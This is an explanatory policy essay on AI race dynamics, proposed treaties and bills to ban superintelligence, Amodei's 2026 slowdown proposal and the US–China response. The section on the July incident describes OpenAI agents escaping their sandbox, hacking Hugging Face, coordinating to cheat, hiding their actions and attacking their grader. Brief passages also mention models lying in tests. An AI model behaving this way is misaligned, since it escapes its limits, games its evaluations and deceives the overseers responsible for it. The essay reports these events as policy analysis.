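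Abiri argues that weaker rules would make security worse. In the near term, they would leave more openings for hackers and propaganda. Later, they would make it easier for small groups to get help with biological weapons, and in the long run they could lead to AGI that nobody can control. A lead over China does not protect the United States from any of these dangers if American companies build the dangerous system themselves.

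### What China seems to want

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI, but only in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like the end point of a race. China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

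Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent. They saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. In his April testimony to a House committee, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) repeated that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a race to AGI is under way, though they note that some people seem to believe it has started.

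Spending figures support the same conclusion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. That is an average of more than $160 billion each, about nine times Alibaba's planned yearly average.

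Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than their government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. But ideas about how to build it vary more in China than in Silicon Valley. Several prominent scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that an AGI would have to interact with the physical world, for example through a robot, and that enlarging language models will not be enough.

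China has also started to talk about the dangers. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for international AI governance that called for keeping the technology safe and controllable. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* describes this cooperative language as probably a mixture of conviction and diplomacy. The language made a useful contrast with the American plan of the same month, which called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

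Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note in The Wire China that Xi Jinping and other Politburo members had already proposed an oversight system for AI security in a 2024 resolution. In February 2025, leading Chinese researchers and policy experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

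These steps suggest that Chinese leaders take at least some of the risks seriously, which makes cooperation easier to imagine. They are weaker evidence that China will hold back, because a government that fears superintelligence may also start to want it, as Aschenbrenner expected. The older argument that China was not racing because its advisers thought AGI was far away is less reassuring if those advisers are changing their minds.

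### Why an American planner might still worry

Governments usually plan for what a rival could do, because a rival's aims can change much faster than its factories. On this view, the place of AGI in China's plans matters less than the country's engineers, its electricity and the quality of its models. Abiri takes his figures on the shrinking gap as evidence that no lead lasts, but someone who favors racing could equally take them as evidence of how easily America might lose.

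Low spending is also an ambiguous sign of China's intentions. Brookings attributes it partly to American export controls, which limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can get, and partly to a shortage of capital. China may therefore be trying to win despite spending little. If the controls are keeping China from racing, their supporters can say the policy is working.

Researchers at CSET dispute the claim about aims as well. They agree that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but they say it "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They say the state backs large models like DeepSeek's, brain-inspired AI, systems that connect brains to computers, and robots that learn from the physical world. Counting giant data centers would miss much of this effort.

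China might also reach AGI without making it a national goal. If DeepSeek or Alibaba built it, the Communist Party could take control of it the next day. The race story requires a Chinese company to be close behind, and several are.

These points make "fiction" too strong a word for the competition as a whole. Chinese companies want AGI, and their models are close to the American ones. There is still little public evidence of a crash program run by the Chinese state, so the word fits that idea better. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state project of the kind Washington fears would probably require. Its support for many different approaches looks more like ordinary science policy than a rush to build AGI.

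Amadori and colleagues, two of whom work at the campaign group ControlAI, note Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that there is no real race between the United States and China, but they see signs that one could start. They cite the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of a planned 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) investment in AI and robotics, and reports that Beijing has told leading AI experts to avoid traveling to the United States. They want governments to negotiate before relations get worse.

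### The disagreement with the "suicide race"

Tegmark warns that nobody can win the race, but he mostly assumes that there is one. So does *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which describes nations and corporations as "forced" to develop AI rapidly to stay competitive. Amadori and colleagues observe that some people who expect AI to cause extinction accept much of what supporters of racing say about competition between the superpowers, and add that the competition makes the danger worse.

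Ó hÉigeartaigh has reason to think that this concedes too much. A senator who hears about a suicide race with China may believe that the race is real but doubt that it is suicidal, and so become more eager to win it. Telling the senator that China has not started racing removes the reason to race, whether or not superintelligence is deadly.

But his own argument could make people complacent. Someone who hears that the race is a fiction may forget the race between American companies, which he considers real and which could produce an uncontrollable system even if China played no part. Tegmark's view is also closer to his than the slogan suggests, since Tegmark called the problem of China "overhyped" in 2023 and expects both governments to restrain their own companies.

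The disagreement matters most for what the United States should do first. If China is already racing, slowing down safely requires an agreement with Beijing and a way to verify it. If China isn't racing, Congress could pass rules for American companies now and talk to Beijing in the meantime. Rendall and colleagues recommend both rules and talks, partly because they think the race story could push China into a race it has so far avoided. Aschenbrenner would answer that the United States might never regain a lead it lost at the wrong moment, which is a reason to watch China's computing power closely while the rules take effect.

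## Campaigns for a treaty or a ban on superintelligence

Some campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence, either permanently or until someone can show that it is safe. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, a prohibition would have no set end.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an early draft treaty in the same year as the pause letter. It proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and drew on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Many experts had already endorsed international rules in general, and the UN secretary-general had backed an international AI agency, but few people had specified what those rules would contain.

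### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025. Its single 30-word sentence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement was not another request for a temporary pause.

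Neither condition has a date, so the ban could last two years or a century. The first also puts the burden of proof on developers. Work would stay illegal until most experts agreed it was safe, and experts in this field agree on very little. The second lets the public refuse a superintelligence even if every expert called it safe, for instance because people expected it to take their jobs. The sentence doesn't specify how either condition would be measured or who would enforce the ban.

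Leaving all that out made the statement easy to sign. The Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, the two most-cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Signatories as different as Bannon and Prince Harry probably would not have agreed on the powers of a regulator.

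The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety later put the total at over 50,000, well above the pause letter's early count. Anyone could sign online, so the totals are a better measure of the campaign's reach than of expert opinion.

*AI Data Center Moratorium*, a March 2026 bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office that would stop the construction of new AI data centers, quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement among its reasons.

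### What a treaty would contain

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out a month before the statement, makes the starkest case for a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction, whoever built it. They want every country to stop trying to build one and large collections of AI chips to be monitored internationally. As a last resort, they want governments to be ready to destroy a data center that breaks the rules. By their reasoning, a ban would fail if some countries ignored it, because a single superintelligence anywhere would be enough to cause extinction.

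Four of their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the articles of a treaty for such a ban, with notes on precedents, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They share the book's pessimism but argue that the treaty would be justified even if the chance of extinction were only 10 percent.

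The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
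| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The top limit is low. DeepSeek used about three times as many operations as it would allow to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, but developers could not make large changes to them. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

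Limits on training work only if someone knows where the chips are, so within 120 days each member would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into buildings it had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Members would hand over a register of these chips, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A company planning a medium-sized training run would have to submit its code and data in advance, and inspectors would have to be in the building to approve the run.

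The number 16 comes from calculating how long a cluster of that size would take to train a model. It needs about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need a hundred times as long, nearly two years, to reach 10²⁴, so a cheat with a small hidden cluster would progress slowly. But each year engineers have found ways to reach the same level of ability with about a third as many operations. After four more years at that rate, the job would take 1/81 of the computing, and the hidden cluster could finish it in about nine days.

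This is why the draft also bans some research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. Members would forbid work on better general-purpose AI and on anything that would make the treaty harder to verify. They would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and spying. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work.

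A council would run the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and each could veto decisions. States that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. That wording could cover sabotage or an air strike, and gathering the chips in a few known places would make either easier.

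The halt might last decades. Before lifting it, governments might want years of successful alignment research, agreement that the methods work, and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. These conditions are more specific than the statement's, though someone would still have to judge when they had been met.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent attempt to ban superintelligence under American law comes from Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced the proposal on September 3, 2026, and unveiled the legislation on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

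*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cites recent incidents as the reason for the bill. In one from July, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also quotes earlier promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or delay work that got ahead of their safeguards, and the sponsors present the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises. They put much of the blame on "AI oligarchs", unlike the Moloch story, in which nobody is in charge.

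Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) set out the main provisions:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could build or deploy a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
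- **A ban on "precursor" traits.** These include the capacity to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify the system's own functions.
- **A temporary pause.** It would cover work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.
- **Licensing afterward.** Companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before development and get approval before public release.
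- **Action abroad.** The department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the firm.

The definition of superintelligence narrowed in the three weeks between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the bill covers only those that exceed it. The earlier wording could have immediately outlawed OpenAI's Astra model, which was released on the day of the announcement and which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI. The bill still sets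 a lower bar than most definitions of superintelligence.

Several current employees of AI companies signed a statement of support. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to an Associated Press story published by Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe". These endorsements show that some employees of the companies have this fear, but not how many.

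The bill has poor prospects. Republicans controlled Congress when the sponsors introduced it, and lawmakers had failed to agree on much weaker rules. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic campaign group, declined to endorse the ban. It praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". The 2025 statement had avoided losing support in this way by leaving out the details.

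The main regulatory proposals in Congress in early December 2026 are milder. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models case by case. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, as the Sanders–Casar bill would, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

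### Would it outlaw the AI people already use?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would make today's leading models illegal. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows one of the six, and a company could break the law recklessly as well as intentionally. The sponsors themselves said in their press release on the bill that current models can already automate research to build smarter AI.

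Schlangen is right about the wording. The trait of deceiving people is at least as broad, since researchers have already caught models lying in tests. Read literally, "possess" might even cover someone who had downloaded a free model with one of these traits.

The sponsors could reply that they mean to reach today's most advanced models, because they think the companies have already lost control of some of them. According to their summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to fix a model and keep it. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. To fit that description, the bill would need a threshold for each trait, such as how much a model speeds up research. Congress could add these thresholds and still keep the ban.

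Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. It would drop most of the list but make the definition of "automate" even more important. Programmers at every AI company now use AI to write code, so the law would have to define how much of this is allowed.

ITIF (2026) objects to the aim as well as the wording. Its president, Daniel Castro, said a ban would mean giving up faster medical research, higher productivity and lower costs for families. Supporters of a ban can answer that people would keep the AI they have and that narrow tools could keep improving. This would reduce the loss but not eliminate it, since a better general model might find a cure that a narrow one would miss. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits among the drawbacks of their treaty and accept them to avoid extinction.

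### Can anyone verify a ban?

Scher and colleagues reject a system in which countries volunteer their chips for monitoring, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. Under their draft, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, satellite images and informants, and inspectors could demand to see a suspicious building. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them and most are made in Taiwan. The draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

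Once inspectors find a data center, they still have to tell whether it is being used for training or for ordinary use, and this is a weak point of Katzke and Futerman's plan. Chips that can report this reliably and resist tampering are still in development, so the draft by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors physical access to the hardware. That would help, but it would also let Chinese inspectors into the American AI industry's most valuable buildings. The draft limits what inspectors can take away, but Scher and colleagues concede that secrets might leak.

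A more serious difficulty has grown since they drafted the treaty in 2025. The treaty controls training and mostly leaves the use of existing models alone. They warn that this works only if governments stop before anyone has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI research, because afterward inspectors would also have to police how people use such a model.

That point may already be close. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research. If the trend continues, a treaty signed in 2027 would need rules on how companies use their most capable models, and compliance would be much harder to check than the size of a training run.

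A country could also break the treaty openly. Since the chips would still exist, it could expel the inspectors and immediately start a large training run, which is the sudden breakout that Aschenbrenner feared. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would solve this, since rebuilding might take a decade or more, but would also take away the AI people use now. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on quick detection and a credible threat to disable them. It is doubtful that this threat would stop a nuclear power, just as it was with Hendrycks's plan to deter rivals by sabotage.

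### The countries that would not obey

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did nothing about other countries, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they come from people who want a ban, and they count against an American law without an international agreement to back it.

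The Sanders–Casar bill would apply in the United States at once and leave an international agreement to diplomats. According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international deal. The sponsors' summary mentions export controls and coordination with allies, which could slow a foreign rival but would not stop one. The sponsors' case for acting first is stronger if, as they believe, the most urgent danger comes from American companies. A domestic ban would then remove the nearest threat and gain some time, even if others caught up later. American negotiators could also cite the ban in talks with Beijing.

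An American ban could still leave China ahead, even though China had not been racing to build superintelligence. The bill would be safer if part of it took effect only once China had agreed to similar limits, though China could then block those American safety rules by refusing to agree.

The nuclear record is a mixed precedent for a global treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and most historians would count it a success. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence ban could not allow even one. Their draft therefore goes beyond the nuclear treaty and obliges members at least not to obstruct action against non-members.

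They also admit that leaders might one day have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it because they suspect a secret project. The stag hunt would then begin again, with each side less trusting than before.

### Who would control the enforcers?

The draft treaty would create a body with the power to find every large AI chip, approve training runs and keep track of researchers. Two governments, one of them a one-party state, would hold most of that power. A country such as India or Brazil would have to open its data centers to inspectors but would get a vote on the council only if the two founders agreed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards.

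Their main defense is that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they write, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. But elsewhere in the paper they argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. If so, the choice would be between an overbearing regulator and a superintelligence that nobody controls. The warning about a tiny ruling group is therefore most persuasive to readers who are more hopeful about alignment than Scher and colleagues are.

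The American bill has a more ordinary version of the problem. The pause would end only when the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules, so a president who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty, and one who wanted no pause could quickly fill them with people who would write weak rules. Congress could reduce both risks with deadlines and an independent board, but somebody would still have to decide which companies got charters, and large AI companies would have an obvious reason to influence that decision.

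### What the news reports explained

The 2025 statement contained no mechanism for a ban, so news reports had little to say about one. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) put Prince Harry first in its headline and named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon before Hinton in its text. It also explained what superintelligence means and quoted the statement's condition about scientific consensus. The Future of Life Institute listed coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post, so the celebrities seem to have drawn the attention the organizers wanted.

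The bill gave reporters more to work with. Its headlines named Sanders often and leaned toward punishment. Besides the stories from Stan, Roll Call, Fortune and Axios, four others give a fair idea of the range:

- Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, led with the penalties for the conservative Daily Wire.
- TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) finished its headline with the threat of 20 years in prison.
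- Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* compared superintelligence to enriched uranium under the headline.
- Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, presented the bill for Semafor partly as a test for Democrats who might run for president.

All eight headlines mention a ban, and three mention penalties. None mentions China, a race or the bill's chances in Congress. MeriTalk and Gizmodo reported on the bill as though Sanders had introduced it on September 3, although his office had only announced "forthcoming legislation".

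The articles were better than the headlines. Fortune explained the definition, the pause, the new department and the need for federal approval before mentioning the "long odds" in Congress. Stan gave the computing threshold and explained when the pause would end. Roll Call described the precursor traits and the plans that companies would have to submit. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, compared the bill with the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill from the same day whose guidelines for AI agents would be voluntary. A reader of any of these would have learned much more about how the plan worked than readers in 2023 learned about how the pause letter would be enforced, mainly because the letter had no enforcement plan.

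Readers would have learned less about how the United States could tell whether China was keeping to a ban. Roll Call came closest to explaining this. It reported that the bill would require diplomacy and quoted Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, who wanted an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". It also quoted President Trump's answer to the whole idea, "whoever wins superintelligence wins", from a speech at the United Nations that week.

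## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and how governments answered

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the whole AI industry to slow down. He heads one of the companies that would be restricted by the bill Sanders and Casar unveiled eleven days later. Within a day of the essay, leaders of his main American rivals had agreed with him. For three years, most of the people warning against the race had been outsiders or former employees. Now the companies' own leaders were saying something similar, although they went on competing.

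### The incident and the resignation

In the July incident that Sanders and Casar cited, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the closed environment they were supposed to work in and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Martin writes that the agents organized themselves to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had set them and hid what they were doing. According to Amodei, they also attacked targets unrelated to those tasks and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

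Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. The agents seem to have been trying only to get a good score. The incident alarmed specialists because the agents worked together against OpenAI's restrictions without being told to. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and published a report in August.

Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. His estimate depends on AI improving as fast as he expects.

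Neither account shows that competition caused the incident, since a company with no rivals could also lose track of its agents. Amodei treats it as a problem for the whole industry because similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. He wants every leading developer to act as though the incident had happened at its own company.

Days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, warned in a post that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. The post went viral, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then echoed the warning.

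A resignation weakens a common reply to such warnings, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Someone who has just given up his job at one of them has little to gain from exaggerating. His resignation does not prove that the danger is real, because sincere people can be wrong.

Martin also mentions an Anthropic report that users in unnamed countries had tried to get its model, Claude, to help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. He adds that more people were using AI themselves by then and could see how powerful it was.

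### What Amodei proposed

Amodei says he changed his mind because of the incident at OpenAI and because of recursive self-improvement. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. He thinks companies should pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

He had previously relied on the "race to the top", in which companies compete partly on safety. In the roofers' town, one firm would advertise its scaffolding, homeowners would prefer that firm, and the other two would put their scaffolding back up to win customers. This kind of competition works only if customers can see the difference and care about it. A homeowner can see scaffolding from the street, but a business that buys access to an AI model can't easily tell how well the developer has aligned it, and most of the people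 an uncontrolled system would hurt are not customers.

Amodei still wants a race to the top, and he presents his new plan as a way to encourage one. The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. They check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the other companies.
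2. **Coordination among democracies.** AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The steps do not have to come in this order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others. He took the first step from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. This step matters for the rest of the plan because a company that promises to slow down has to be able to prove it, and someone who tests only finished models learns little about what the company is training next.

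The second step has a legal problem. Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support, presumably because antitrust law treats rivals that agree to hold back a product as a cartel. So the companies can't simply settle the matter among themselves, as Harris had suggested on NBC in 2023.

"Pacing", as Amodei describes it, means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He writes that progress "will still seem fast". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described his essay as announcing a "precautionary slowdown". However, the step Anthropic committed to on its own was to let in evaluators, which makes a slowdown easier to check but does not cause one.

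### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive, cheat or hack. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can observe the faults and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

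This is a better account of what a delay is for than the pause letter gave. It resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leading firm waits for safety knowledge to catch up. But it covers only one use of a delay. The institute behind the 2023 letter also wanted auditors, regulators and a way to track computing power, and people could have started work on all of those without a more capable model to study. If they had, Amodei's second and third steps might be easier now.

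His argument could also justify waiting too long. A more capable model is always more useful to study, so every year a developer can say that the most useful research will become possible with the next one. Amodei's reply is in effect that self-improvement has begun and that critical levels of ability may be close. Anyone who accepts his general argument still has to judge when to stop, and the companies that make the models have the most information about that and the most to lose by stopping early.

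Amodei is proposing a delay of a year or two, though he has personal reasons to take its harms seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of the delay.

### What the rivals agreed to

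The day before the essay appeared, Sam Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, calls this an attempt to appeal to their egos. In a later post, Altman supported a coordinated slowdown, asked the American government to help arrange it, and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Harris had used the same word on NBC three and a half years earlier, after OpenAI had started the race.

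Leaders at Google and xAI, Elon Musk's company, agreed with Amodei within 24 hours, according to Martin. They and Altman endorsed slowing development as AI nears the point where it could improve itself without human oversight. That leaves open how much to slow down, for how long and who would verify it. Musk signed the 2023 letter and announced xAI less than four months later, so his support for a slowdown is weak evidence of what his company will do.

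Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. This is better evidence of sincerity than a post because a delay hurts the company and its investors, though OpenAI can reverse it at any time. ABC News reported that Altman had "dialed back" his company's AI development, but Forlini describes the same post as a request for a coordinated slowdown. A request is much weaker, since a company can ask for a slowdown and keep going at full speed until it gets one.

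### How the coverage explained the obstacle

Martin uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why companies that agree on the danger don't slow down. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to go first without some assurance that the other won't take advantage, and he says the same of Google and xAI. Strictly speaking, a company that would slow down if it had that assurance is in a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. This diagnosis is more hopeful because the evaluators in Amodei's first step could supply some of the assurance.

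But Martin also describes a temptation that assurances would not remove. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell in the week after the essay, which gave executives an idea of how investors would react to a real slowdown. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could make up as much as 2.5 percent of the American economy in 2027. A government worried about growth therefore has its own reason to hope the companies keep going. He thinks the industry prefers pacing to an indefinite pause partly because it assumes someone will eventually build the technology.

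ABC News focused more on the race between countries. It reported that the executives cited competition with Chinese companies as a key reason for their urgency, and quoted Amodei's warning that those companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because both have also declared AI valuable for global competition.

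Martin's article and the ABC story probably leave readers with different ideas of what to do. If the obstacle is distrust among four American companies, Congress could remove it with a law that binds all of them. Such a law looks risky, though, if the obstacle is China and Beijing hasn't agreed to something similar.

### The first answers from Washington and Beijing

Both governments rejected the idea on Monday, September 14. Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that "whoever wins AI, wins!" Around the same time, he called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage. Huang put him on speakerphone, and the audience heard Trump say, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress."

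In Beijing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. Unlike Trump, who rejected controls, Guo accepted the need for international rules but treated the alarm as an obstacle to them.

Forlini reports that many in China saw the proposed slowdown as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" that came conveniently just as Chinese models were closing the gap. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power. Chen thinks China doesn't need American permission to speed up or slow down.

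The essay partly supports Babic's charge. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and he still opposes selling advanced chips to China.

A speed limit also favors whoever is ahead. If Chinese developers are six months behind the Americans and both sides halve their speed, the Chinese would need twelve months to reach the point where the Americans are today. A Chinese official might fully accept the warnings about loss of control and still object to an agreement that doubled that time.

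But a proposal can serve its author's interests and still be right about the danger. American negotiators could answer the objection by offering something in return, such as looser limits on chips. Amodei rejects that trade because chips would help China catch up, which is probably why a Chinese negotiator would want it.

Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of the most advanced models. But Triolo thought an agreement was still "a long way" off, because the two governments had not settled which models should be tested, how to test them or what part governments should play.

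### The UN and the Washington summit

On September 23, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The ambassadors heard from both the company that had lost control of its agents and the company the agents had attacked. The briefing had no legal force. The council can pass resolutions that bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto them. The same week, OpenAI called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing warnings.

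American officials were already working on a channel with China. The previous Sunday, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept export controls on chips out of the proposal. This made the proposal easier to accept but set aside the dispute that China cared about most.

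Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two sides also held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, as part of that month's trade talks. Xi then came to Washington on a state visit and said in his opening remarks at the summit that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical but differ in two ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". The White House also called the subject "Super Intelligence", whereas the Chinese statement called it AI.

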